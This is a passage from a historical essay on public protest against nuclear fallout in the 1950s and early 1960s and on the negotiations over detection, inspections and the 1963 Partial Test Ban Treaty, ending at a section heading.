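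Japan was the only country that had suffered atomic attack, and now there was fallout in its food. Tamaki Uemura, president of the Japanese Young Women's Christian Association, wrote to President Eisenhower's wife that fish was a "must item" in the Japanese diet. Campaigners collected an estimated 35 million signatures for a ban on nuclear weapons, in a country of about 88 million people. Within five weeks of the explosion, Nehru had called for a "stand still" agreement. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea on April 30, arguing that the United States was ahead and that Moscow could use a moratorium to catch up and then break it.

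After the Bravo test, campaigners could name the victims and the explosion that had injured them. They could never identify particular victims of the strontium-90 in American milk or the explosion it came from, so the later campaign had to rely on the authority of scientists.

### Petitions and organizations

In April 1957, Radio Oslo broadcast Albert Schweitzer's appeal against nuclear testing. Schweitzer, a theologian who ran a hospital in central Africa, had won the Nobel Peace Prize. He was not an expert on radiation, but millions of people admired him, and Pope Pius XII endorsed his appeals.

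Linus Pauling spoke at Washington University in St. Louis a few weeks later and called strontium-90 "a new hazard to the human race". He and two faculty members there, the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner, then drafted a petition for a halt to nuclear tests. By January 1958, when Pauling presented it to the United Nations, 9,235 scientists had signed, according to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*. The total later passed 11,000. The signatures made it difficult for officials to dismiss Pauling as a lone crank, though they could not settle how much harm a small dose of radiation does.

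New organizations gave ordinary people a way to join the protests. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started in the United States in 1957. In Britain, the National Council for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons Tests grew into the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which opposed the bombs as well as the tests. At Easter 1958, several thousand people walked for four days from London to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, and tens of thousands joined similar marches in the 1960s. Most of the British public favored a test ban, but British governments quietly resisted one until the country had tested its own hydrogen bombs and, in 1958, secured American help with its weapons.

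### Information without a demand

A month after he helped to draft the petition, Commoner wrote to Pauling that he wanted to start a local group to give the public the facts about fallout "so that people can decide for themselves". This became the Committee for Nuclear Information, which later collected the baby teeth. Its members wrote magazine articles and spoke to groups such as Kiwanis clubs, explaining what scientists did and did not know about fallout. Unlike the petition, the committee took no position on whether the tests should stop.

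Earl Ubell, science editor of the *New York Herald Tribune*, also complained in a WGBH broadcast that the public knew too little about fallout "to make intelligent decisions". He blamed the press, the schools and the scientists themselves.

Neutrality helped the tooth survey win local support. School superintendents gave it access to their pupils, the mayor proclaimed a Tooth Survey Week, radio and television stations donated airtime, and a department store let a child dressed as a giant tooth hand out forms. Few of them would have done as much for a campaign against government policy, and the US Public Health Service, which paid for the survey's laboratory, would hardly have funded one. Neutrality also offered some protection at a time when scientists who questioned nuclear tests could be suspected of Communist sympathies.

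The committee's founders were less neutral than its policy. Commoner had already called for a halt to testing in his own name. History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* describes the committee as opposed to bomb tests and says the university's scientists saw that a tooth study could change policy. Their views do not make the measurements less reliable. But the committee could supply figures without asking for a ban, and campaigners could use those figures to argue for one.

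Parents who received the facts did not always know how to act on them. One wrote to the committee that a doctor had recommended freezing milk to halve its strontium-90, though freezing has no effect on radioactivity. Another asked for any results on the strontium-90 in "our children and what it is doing", but the committee could not answer.

### Milk and mothers

Women Strike for Peace began in September 1961, after both superpowers had resumed testing, when Dagmar Wilson invited a few women to her home in Washington. They called a one-day strike for November 1 and spread the word by telephone and chain letter. Robinson (2021) writes in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* that many of them belonged to SANE but had lost patience with its hierarchy and its cautious male leaders. Ethel Taylor, who organized the strike in Philadelphia, said that fallout was "an emergency, not merely an issue".

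The usual turnout figure, 50,000 women in 60 cities, comes from the organizers. Amy Swerdlow, a member who later wrote the group's history, could not verify it. It would mean an average of more than 800 women per city, but a *New York Times* headline the next day, listed in New Histories, reads "300 Women Protest Here Against Nuclear Testing". The newspaper may have counted only one of several gatherings in New York, but the headline is a reason to treat 50,000 as an upper estimate.

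The women used the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison" and urged families to boycott fresh milk. They explained how to cook with powdered milk, and one campaign told customers to threaten to cancel their home deliveries unless dairies removed the contamination. Powdered milk gave some protection against iodine-131, another substance in fallout. Half of any iodine-131 decays every eight days, so little remains after a few months of storage, but storing milk that long barely reduces its strontium-90.

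An ordinary family could do little about nuclear war, except perhaps build a shelter. But mothers bought milk every day, and they did not need to understand military strategy to have an opinion on what their children drank. The members called themselves "ordinary housewives", wore hats and white gloves to demonstrations, and brought their children. This helped them with the press and made it harder for opponents to portray them as dangerous radicals. The image came easily because most of them were white and middle-class.

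There is some evidence that health was the better way to reach people. In April 1957, researchers at the University of Michigan asked Americans which kinds of science story interested them. Sixty percent said they would be very interested in the effects of atomic bombs on human beings, for which the sample headline was "will atom bomb tests affect your health". The figure was 70% for new treatments for disease and 22% for rockets and space travel. These figures come from *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of more than 500 opinion surveys. When Gallup asked people in 1959 to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, only 1 to 3% named nuclear testing.

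But Graham also found that Americans were more interested in the chance of war than in testing or fallout. Fear of war was therefore already widespread, and fallout in milk probably gave frightened people a reason to act and something specific to ask for. It is unlikely to have alarmed many people who had never worried about the bomb.

### What Americans told the pollsters

The figures commonly cited for the rise in American support for a test ban, 20% in 1954 and 63% in 1957, probably come from different poll questions. In April 1954, a month after Bravo, 71% of Americans wanted their country to go ahead with its hydrogen bomb tests, so at most 29% wanted it to stop. In April 1957, Gallup asked whether the United States should agree to stop if "all other nations, including Russia" did. Someone could have supported the American tests in 1954 and a mutual ban in 1957 without changing their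 mind.

In surveys in 1955 and 1956, interviewers asked separately about a unilateral halt and a mutual one. When they asked whether the United States should stop its tests, 80% said no and 15% said yes. They then asked the 80% about an agreement by all countries, including Russia, and 62% of them, or half of the whole sample, thought it a good idea. If the 15% would also have accepted such an agreement, total support was 65%, already as high as the 63% reported for 1957, before SANE existed and before Schweitzer's broadcast. In July 1957, when Gallup asked about stopping the tests "at this time" without mentioning other countries, most people still wanted them to continue.

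The table gives the results for which Graham reports figures. The wordings are shortened.

| Date | Where | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | United States | Go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests? | 71% yes |
| 1955–1956 | United States | Should the United States stop its tests? | 80% no, 15% yes |
| 1955–1956 | United States | Should all countries agree to stop? | 65% in favor (combined from two questions) |
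| April 1957 | United States | Is there "real danger" from the fallout of current tests? | 52% yes |
| May 1958 | Minnesota | Carry out or cancel this year's Pacific tests? | 62% carry out, 24% cancel |
| March 1960 | Minnesota | Is it a good or poor idea to start tests again this year? | 51% poor, 28% good |
| September 1961 | Minnesota | Approve of the United States testing again after Russia did? | 89% approve |
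| November 1961 | Iowa | Should the United States resume tests in the atmosphere? | 55% yes, 32% no |
| November 1961 | United States | Is there enough fallout in the air now to be a danger? | 61% no |

The share of people who could say something accurate about fallout rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, the largest increase Graham found on any nuclear issue. But people tended to see fallout as a future problem, and only 10 to 20% of the public gave it as their reason for wanting to stop tests or sign a treaty. In the Minnesota poll of May 1958, for instance, 44% of those who would have canceled the tests mentioned fallout or health, which is about one in ten of everyone interviewed.

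Graham concludes that worry about fallout explains little of the support for a ban. His figures may understate its influence, since a person who answered "peace" could also have been worried about fallout in milk. All the surveys on a test ban agreement also came after Bravo, so they cannot show what people would have thought without it. In February 1950, after President Truman announced that the United States would build a hydrogen bomb, a poll found that 69% of Americans wanted another attempt at an agreement with Russia to control atomic and hydrogen bombs. The question was not about a test ban, but the result suggests that many people wanted mutual limits years before they had heard of strontium-90.

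The distinction mattered in the 1956 presidential election. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs, and spoke often about fallout. Eisenhower replied that this would be a one-sided concession, and had two cabinet members and Strauss prepare an official answer, as Time's *The Campaign* reported. Graham faults Stevenson for failing to insist on a mutual ban, which most voters would have supported. But voters may have heard more than one version of the plan, because pollsters that autumn described it as "assuming Russia and England will do the same".

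American opinion turned against testing only during the moratorium. Graham found a majority against American atmospheric tests in only one survey between 1945 and 1963, the Minnesota poll of March 1960. By the first half of 1961, most people wanted to resume testing, even though the Soviet Union had not yet done so. The wording of the questions may explain part of this change. In 1960, interviewers said only that there had been no tests for more than a year. In 1961, before asking the question, they reminded people that the United States had stopped testing in the hope of a treaty and that no one had signed one.

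American support for testing grew further when the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. In September 1961, 89% of Minnesotans approved of the US resuming its own tests, which were then underground. Americans were more divided about atmospheric tests, which would add to the fallout. Slightly more opposed them than supported them in November, but by March 1962 more than 60% were in favor. Women Strike for Peace therefore held its first protest while public opinion was moving toward testing. A large minority of Americans shared the group's position, and a majority did only when it asked both sides to stop.

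### Official reassurance and investigation

In the month after Bravo, the government released photographs of its first hydrogen bomb test and showed a half-hour film of it on prime-time television. When a reporter asked Strauss at a press conference on March 31, 1954, how powerful such a bomb could be, he said that one could "take out a city". Officials kept other facts quiet. When a West Coast cannery found three radioactive tuna from Japan that summer, the State Department decided not to tell even its embassy in Tokyo for the time being.

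As attention moved to milk, officials compared the readings with a permitted limit. The Public Health Service announced in 1958 that a lifetime of drinking St. Louis milk would give a person about a quarter of the safe exposure. This reassured only people who believed that a safe exposure existed. Edward Teller went further, writing in *Life* magazine that radiation from the tests "may conceivably be helpful".

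The government also made concessions, which Graham attributes to public opinion. Soon after Bravo, Eisenhower promised not to build larger hydrogen bombs. In 1955 he appointed Harold Stassen as a cabinet-level adviser on disarmament, and his administration dropped its opposition to outside studies of fallout by the National Academy of Sciences and the United Nations. In 1959 Eisenhower moved supervision of radiation safety from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had been judging the safety of its own bombs, to a new Federal Radiation Council. None of these steps limited testing, but the Commission lost its monopoly on official advice about the risk.

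Meanwhile, American officials looked for Communists. In 1954 the American embassy in Tokyo asked the Japanese government what politics the Lucky Dragon's crew and their relatives held and whether the men listened to Communist radio. The Foreign Ministry found no Communist connection. In the United States, intelligence agencies and congressional committees investigated SANE and Pauling, according to History News Network. The accusations damaged SANE's reputation and helped drive away some of the women who founded Women Strike for Peace. The new group kept no membership lists that investigators could demand.

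In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated supposed Communist influence, summoned 14 leaders of Women Strike for Peace. Supporters filled the room with their children, applauded the witnesses and handed them roses. The first witness, Blanche Posner, told the congressmen that mothers who put breakfast on the table saw "not only the Wheaties and milk" but strontium-90 and iodine-131. One newspaper column was headlined "Peace Gals Make Red Hunters Look Silly" (Bush 2017, *Bella Abzug and Women Strike for Peace*). The hearing won the group sympathy and confidence, whereas similar accusations had split SANE.

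### Pressure inside the Soviet Union

Soviet citizens could not mount a similar protest because they had no free press, no contested elections and no right to form an independent peace group. Pressure on Khrushchev had to come from people whose work he needed, most importantly the scientists who built his bombs. Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet atomic project, unsuccessfully asked Khrushchev to halt testing in 1958. In July 1961 Andrei Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing against new tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues for meddling in politics, and the tests began on September 1.

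Some Soviet scientists also spoke out publicly, and 219 of them signed Pauling's petition. Their government had been proposing an end to tests since 1955, so a petition addressed to every country suited its position. Kurchatov and Sakharov took a greater risk when they asked Khrushchev to give up tests he had decided to carry out.

These scientists knew things that the public did not, such as the readings of strontium-90 in Soviet food and bone. In September 1957 an explosion at a nuclear plant near the town of Kyshtym, in the Urals, forced the evacuation of about 10,000 people, and the government kept it secret. An accident that contaminated outsiders had set off a decade of protest in the United States, but such an accident in the Soviet Union could influence only the few people allowed to know about it.

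American opponents of a ban could therefore argue that protest weakened only the United States. Much of the public shared their distrust of the Soviet Union. In April 1957, 87% of Minnesotans said they could not count on the Soviet Union to stop testing if the United States did.

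## How the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban

Most Americans who wanted a test ban wanted the Soviet Union to stop testing too, but few trusted it to do so. A treaty therefore had to let each side detect cheating by the other. Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect, but from abroad a small underground test can look like an earthquake, and the negotiators never agreed on how to tell the two apart. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official American history from the LBJ Library, gives that disagreement as the reason a comprehensive ban was impossible in 1963. That year, eight years after the first Soviet proposal, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned the tests they could easily detect but not underground tests.

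### The Geneva system

The experts who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 compared four ways to detect a test. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave and a pulse of radio waves, and it leaves debris that aircraft can collect. Only seismographs can pick up a well-contained underground explosion from a distance.

The American experts wanted 650 monitoring posts around the world, and the Soviet experts wanted 100 to 110. The British brokered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and 10 at sea, with occasional flights to investigate suspicious events. The experts believed that this "Geneva system" could detect atmospheric tests down to 1 kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, less than half the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

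On August 21, 1958, the experts announced that a "workable and effective" control system was feasible. The next day, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, which led to the moratorium. The experts' full report, which attracted much less attention than their announcement, did not settle who would staff the control posts or who would decide when to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor.

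Those two questions took up much of the diplomatic conference that opened in Geneva on October 31. The Soviet Union wanted each country to staff the posts on its own territory, with a few foreigners present. It also wanted the international control commission to act only by unanimous vote, which would have let Moscow veto any inspection of a Soviet site. The United States and Britain wanted half the staff at each post to come from the other nuclear side and half from neutral countries.

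### The American revision and the "big hole"

The technical agreement lasted about four months. In October 1958, just before the moratorium, the United States carried out the Hardtack II series of underground tests. Air Force analysts concluded from the data that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than they had thought. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet delegation that the Geneva system could identify underground tests only down to about 20 kilotons. A reliable system would need more posts, more inspections or both.

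Soviet negotiators called this a diversion and suggested that the Americans had falsified the data. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had privately predicted that the change would look like "a breach of faith". The Americans had not invented the figures, but Burr and Montford report that the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, so the Soviet side was right to challenge the estimate. Because the Air Force kept its work secret, other American scientists did not find the mistake until several years later.

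A second difficulty was theoretical. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a country could muffle an underground test by exploding the bomb in a very large cavity. In a tight hole, the explosion crushes the surrounding rock and drives it outward, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses on the walls more gently, so the rock flexes and springs back. This method, called decoupling, could in theory make a 300-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one.

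Muffling an underground test was difficult because of the digging it required. A panel under the physicist Robert Bacher estimated that even a 10-kiloton bomb would need a hole of about a million cubic meters, the volume of a sphere about 124 meters across, at a cost of $2 million to $4 million. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the explosive force, a 300-kiloton test would need a sphere nearly 390 meters across, deep underground, and the country would have to hide the excavated rock. John McCloy, who advised the government on disarmament, thought the difficulties "almost insurmountable". But the theory that a large enough hole would muffle a blast held up under scrutiny, even from the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a ban. According to an American adviser in Geneva, Soviet scientists accepted the theory in private conversation and denied it in formal sessions.

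George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, explained the two problems to the president in July 1959. To have a real chance of catching a series of tests below 5 kilotons, he said, inspectors would have to visit the site of every Soviet tremor equivalent to half a kiloton or more, about 1,715 a year. A muffled 100-kiloton test would also produce a signal equivalent to only half a kiloton. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". Nobody at the meeting knew that the figure of 1,715 was based on the mistaken earthquake estimates.

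### Eisenhower's offer of an atmospheric ban

Eisenhower had already proposed a way around the problem on April 13, 1959, when he offered to ban tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 kilometers first, while talks continued on underground tests and tests in space. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for something similar since January so that the United States could keep testing underground. Dulles had resisted because he expected the Soviet Union to walk out of the talks and blame the Americans.

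Khrushchev refused the offer ten days later and called it a "dishonest deal". His government had campaigned for an end to all tests, and the American plan would have let both sides keep testing in the environment where only the United States had any experience. The plan was also more complicated than the 1963 treaty. According to Jacobson and Stein (1966) in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a study based partly on interviews with the American participants, the United States still expected fairly extensive international controls on an atmospheric ban. A year earlier, Senator Albert Gore had said that the country could police such a ban with its own instruments.

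The exchange produced one concession. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had suggested giving each side a fixed number of inspections a year, so that the control commission would not have to vote on each one. In May 1959 Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower that he could accept this and that "no large number would be necessary".

### Twenty inspections or three

An on-site inspection is a visit to a state's territory by foreign or international inspectors to check a suspected violation. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. American officials expected roughly 100 unexplained Soviet tremors a year above that level and wanted to inspect 20% of them, so they demanded about 20 inspections a year. In July the Soviet Union offered three inspections, a number it chose for political reasons.

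Inspecting a sample of tremors was meant to deter cheating, since it could not catch every violation. If a country hid ten tests among 100 tremors and inspectors chose 20 tremors at random, they had about an 89% chance of visiting at least one test site (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With three visits, the chance was about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). For a single secret test, the chances were 20% with 20 visits and 3% with three. The chance of proving a violation was lower, because Bacher's panel found that even a team at the right place might find no proof. But intelligence reports could have helped inspectors choose better than at random.

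American officials disagreed about how reliably a monitoring system had to detect cheating. Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in April 1959, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system if a cheater would run a real risk of exposure, and Eisenhower agreed. McCone objected that this was a new standard. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that no one could evade, and a treaty needed a two-thirds vote there.

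Both governments later changed their figures, as the table shows.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | about 20 a year | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| August 1962 | fewer than 12, number left open | none |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | number left open | none |

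By then the technical case for a large quota had weakened. Project Vela, an American detection research program, found that the Soviet Union had far fewer unexplained tremors than officials had assumed. Jacobson and Stein put the new estimate at 10 to 15 a year above magnitude 4.75. Three inspections would have covered 20 to 30% of those, so by the Americans' own rule the Soviet offer of 1960 had been large enough for the treaty then under discussion. But in 1962 the United States dropped the threshold and proposed to ban underground tests of every size, which raised the number of unexplained tremors to between 50 and 75. Three inspections would have covered only 4 to 6% of them, and eight to ten inspections 11 to 20%.

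Khrushchev objected to inspections mainly because he feared spying, not because of sampling. He told the British ambassador in March 1963 that Western scientists wanted inspections to "introduce spies into the USSR", and later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Soviet Union had fewer weapons than it suggested, so secrecy was part of its defense. He also considered three visits a generous offer, because other Soviet officials wanted fewer, and he complained to his son that if you "hold out a finger to them", "they chop off your whole hand".

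His suspicion was partly justified. Eisenhower and his advisers had discussed the value of having "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union, apart from any tests they might detect. The Americans feared that Soviet scientists would use small secret tests to catch up in battlefield weapons while American laboratories obeyed the treaty. Inspections thorough enough to remove this fear would have made the Soviets more suspicious.

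### The U-2 and the end of the moratorium

The two sides came closest to a wider treaty in the spring of 1960. In March the Soviet Union accepted the American proposal for a threshold, provided that everyone also paused smaller underground tests for four or five years while scientists studied how to detect them. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon advised Eisenhower to refuse, but he agreed to a moratorium of about one year, saying that he "could not stand out against some kind of reasonable solution". The leaders planned to settle its length and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May.

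On May 1, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed. The two sides were still far apart on inspections, although the incident is often blamed for the loss of a treaty. That summer the United States proposed 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. Macmillan later blamed the failure on the American "big hole" obsession, which he said led the Americans to demand too many inspections. The U-2 did confirm the Soviet belief that the United States wanted to look inside the country by any means available.

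The moratorium continued after the failed summit. Eisenhower had announced in December 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. When Kennedy took office in January 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for tests to resume. He hesitated, partly because he expected a hostile reaction abroad. That summer, a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told him that secret Soviet tests were possible, though it had no evidence of any. It also told him that the United States had no urgent need to test.

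Khrushchev was the first to resume testing, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin. When the Soviet Union exploded a bomb on September 1, 1961, American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once. Two days later, Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would monitor with its own equipment. Before Khrushchev had formally replied, the Soviet Union carried out two more tests, and Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. "What choice did we have?" he said afterwards to Adlai Stevenson, now his ambassador to the United Nations. "They had spit in our eye three times."

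A group of American scientists led by Bethe concluded that Soviet laboratories had probably prepared for new tests throughout the moratorium, while American weapons work had slowed. In January 1962 Bethe said that a ban was "no longer a desirable goal". The end of the moratorium also made unverified promises harder to accept. In November 1961 the Soviet Union proposed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, together with an open-ended moratorium on underground tests and no inspections. The American government refused because it had just seen one moratorium end without a treaty and would not commit to another.

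Kennedy was evidently uneasy when he approved new atmospheric tests at a meeting on April 18, 1962. He wanted the first explosion to follow soon after the announcement, and he worried that someone might photograph a mushroom cloud over Nevada. According to a memorandum of the meeting, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department guide to its published records, everyone except the president seemed to think "radiation in milk was no real problem".

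### Two draft treaties

On August 27, 1962, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two treaties at an 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva. The first would have banned all tests. Its international commission would have had 15 members, four from each side of the Cold War and seven from nonaligned countries. Each country would have staffed the monitoring stations on its own territory, with foreign observers present. These terms met some of the old Soviet objections, but the draft still required on-site inspections.

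The second treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It had no commission, no international posts and no inspections. Kennedy's advisers had approved it as a fallback. They presented both treaties at the same time because the Soviet Union was clearly going to reject the first and the nonaligned countries at the conference liked the idea of a partial ban.

The Soviet Union quickly rejected both treaties. Burr and Montford attribute this to its objection to inspections and international control posts, but that can explain only the first refusal, because the second treaty required neither. Moscow still wanted any partial ban to come with a halt to underground tests.

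### From Cuba to Kennedy's speech

The Cuban Missile Crisis two months later gave both leaders a strong reason to try again. In the letters that ended it, Khrushchev asked to continue discussing nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that "perhaps now, as we step back from danger," they could make progress.

A misunderstanding soon spoiled the attempt. On December 19 Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would settle for two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and his aide supported him. To Khrushchev, it seemed that he had overcome resistance at home to accept an American offer, and that the Americans had then demanded more inspections. In talks in New York in January 1963, the Soviet diplomats would not go above three, so the American negotiator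 never had reason to use his authority to accept five.

The inspection quota was the most visible obstacle to a comprehensive ban, but closing the gap of two inspections might not have been enough to secure one. The two sides had not settled how large an area inspectors could search or how they would operate. Jacobson and Stein also doubt that the Senate would have approved the comprehensive treaty the United States was proposing, even if the Soviet Union had accepted it.

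Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev while the official talks were stalled. He met Khrushchev for four hours in December 1962, on a trip that Pope John XXIII helped arrange, and returned in the spring of 1963 at Kennedy's request. Cousins told Khrushchev that Kennedy sincerely wanted a ban but could not win political support at home for one on Soviet terms. Khrushchev still withdrew his offer of three inspections on April 20, but the visit helped Kennedy understand the Soviet view of the dispute. Cousins then contributed to the speech that helped restart the talks.

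Support for a simpler treaty was also growing in the Senate. Thirty-four senators introduced a resolution on May 27 calling for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, without inspections on Soviet territory. Kennedy at first worried that it would undercut his effort to win a comprehensive ban. But Jacobson and Stein conclude that it strengthened his position by showing that a partial treaty would start with considerable support.

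In a speech at American University in Washington on June 10, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and not to see conflict as inevitable. He described a test ban as a practical first step, and announced the Moscow talks and a conditional halt to American atmospheric tests. The speech was the first public announcement of the talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, but the three leaders had already arranged them in private letters. The speech therefore improved the atmosphere for the talks but did not bring them about.

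Khrushchev told the American negotiator in July that Kennedy's speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech. On July 2, in East Berlin, he proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He no longer asked for a moratorium on underground tests, but he also wanted a non-aggression pact between the Western and Soviet military alliances.

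### Ten days in Moscow

Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow whom Khrushchev knew well. Macmillan sent Lord Hailsham, his science minister, with instructions to accept whatever the Americans and Russians agreed. Harriman was to seek a comprehensive ban first and fall back on a partial one.

The first part of those instructions lasted only until the opening meeting on July 15, when Khrushchev said he would allow no inspections. When the visitors offered safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat that promises not to eat the bacon in the room. The negotiators then set underground tests aside and took up the partial draft of August 1962, which the Soviet side accepted with two exceptions.

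The negotiators disagreed over two clauses. The first would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions if the parties consented. The American Atomic Energy Commission hoped to dig canals with them, but Khrushchev thought people around the world would not understand a test ban that permitted explosions in the air. The second gave each party a right to withdraw. Khrushchev considered it unnecessary, since any sovereign state could leave a treaty, but Harriman knew the Senate would insist on it. On July 17 the Americans gave up the clause on peaceful explosions and the Soviet Union accepted a withdrawal clause.

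The negotiators argued for several more days over the wording of the withdrawal clause. Harriman's draft let a country leave in response to another country's nuclear explosions. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, would not accept such a direct reference, possibly because it suggested that Moscow had to do something about China's bomb program. They settled on "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which could still cover a Chinese test without mentioning one.

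Gromyko also pressed for the non-aggression pact. Harriman said the United States would have to consult its allies, and Gromyko eventually agreed to sign the test ban without it. The Soviet side dropped a requirement that France sign before the treaty took effect. The last difficulty was how East Germany could join when the United States did not recognize it as a state. American lawyers solved this by letting each country file its papers in Washington, London or Moscow. The negotiators initialed the text on July 25.

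### What had changed since 1959

By July 1963, each side had proposed a partial ban that the other refused. Comparing the offers shows which disagreements had disappeared.

| Offer | Made by | International controls | Underground tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1959 | United States and Britain | yes | left to further talks | Soviet Union refused |
| September 1961 | United States and Britain | none | allowed | Soviet Union refused |
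| November 1961 | Soviet Union | none | open-ended moratorium | United States and Britain refused |
| August 1962 | United States and Britain | none | allowed | Soviet Union refused |
| July 1963 | Soviet Union | none | allowed | all three agreed |

The Americans made the first large change when they stopped asking for international controls on tests that their own instruments could detect. That removed Khrushchev's fear of spies, and it is hard to imagine the treaty without that change. But it doesn't explain the timing, because Khrushchev turned down two offers without controls before he made nearly the same offer himself. He made the second change between August 1962 and July 1963, when he decided to let underground tests continue.

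That decision put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. By the end of 1962, the United States had carried out 89 underground tests, while the Soviet Union had done almost none, and Soviet weapons officials argued that a partial ban would favor the Americans. Several developments made Khrushchev more willing to accept this. When he refused the offer of September 1961, a large series of Soviet atmospheric tests was just beginning. By mid-1963, his scientists had the results of that series and another in 1962. Sakharov and another leading weapons scientist, Yulii Khariton, had argued that atmospheric tests were harming people's health. The Cuban crisis had given Khrushchev more reason to seek better relations with Washington, and his quarrel with China had made doing so less awkward. The failure of the inspection talks also meant that a comprehensive ban, which he would have preferred, was no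 longer realistic.

All this happened within about a year, so we cannot tell from the records which development was decisive. But the records do rule out better detection as the reason. Vela had improved the prospects for monitoring underground tests, which the treaty did not ban, and both sides had been able to detect most atmospheric tests for years.

Jacobson and Stein give Kennedy some of the credit for having a draft treaty ready. Under Eisenhower, agencies that disagreed about a ban were slow to compromise, and the United States never presented a complete draft. Kennedy studied the technical questions himself and got his government to produce two drafts. When Khrushchev changed his mind, the negotiators could start from a draft written almost a year earlier.

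### The treaty's five articles

The treaty is short because it sets up no organization. Its text, printed in NTI's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), has a preamble and five articles:

- Article I contains the ban itself. Parties must also not encourage or take part in banned explosions anywhere else.
- Article II allows amendments if a majority of all parties approve, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Each of the three therefore has a veto.
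- Article III opens the treaty to every state and sets out how to join.
- Article IV contains the right to withdraw.
- Article V makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic.

None of the treaty's articles deals with verification. Each country relies on its own sensors, aircraft and satellites. A party that suspects a violation has no commission to complain to, and its main remedy is to withdraw. Each party judges for itself whether events justify withdrawal, so the withdrawal clause gave cautious senators and generals a fairly easy way out of the treaty.

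### The Senate and the four safeguards

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and he thought he could lose if the Joint Chiefs of Staff testified against the treaty. He had included senators in the delegation to the signing ceremony, and his officials assured the Chiefs that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. On August 12 the Chiefs gave their support. They believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs and feared that "euphoria" would weaken Western vigilance, but judged that the treaty's political benefits were greater. They attached four conditions, which became known as the safeguards:

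- an aggressive program of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories that would continue to improve the technology
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests if national security required it
- better equipment to monitor other countries' nuclear activities.

Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser who had gone to Moscow with Harriman, later said the Chiefs had charged a "high price". The third safeguard alone, which kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready until 1993, cost a total of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. The conditions also meant that the treaty's military supporters backed it partly because testing would continue.

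At the hearings in August, Edward Teller called the treaty a step "away from safety" and possibly toward war. He and other opponents argued that without atmospheric tests the United States could neither be sure that its missile silos would survive an attack nor develop a good missile defense. They also argued that the Soviet Union would keep its lead in the largest bombs. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, answered that American forces were clearly superior and that the country would detect any major Soviet violation. His argument was easier to make than it would have been for a comprehensive ban, because the treaty allowed small underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

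Eisenhower endorsed the treaty, as did Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, who was skeptical at first. Unions, churches and peace groups lobbied for it, and in late August polls found more than 60% of Americans in favor and less than 20% opposed. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 16 to 1. On September 24 the full Senate approved it 80 to 19, with 14 more votes than it needed. Kennedy ratified it on October 7, and it entered into force three days later. By then, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing larger underground tests.

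## What the treaty achieved and how much of it protest explains

The Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most of the contamination from nuclear tests but did little to slow the development of American weapons. Campaigners had wanted the treaty to achieve both. Historians still disagree about whether the governments gave up atmospheric tests because of protest or for strategic reasons.

### Less strontium-90, but no fewer American tests

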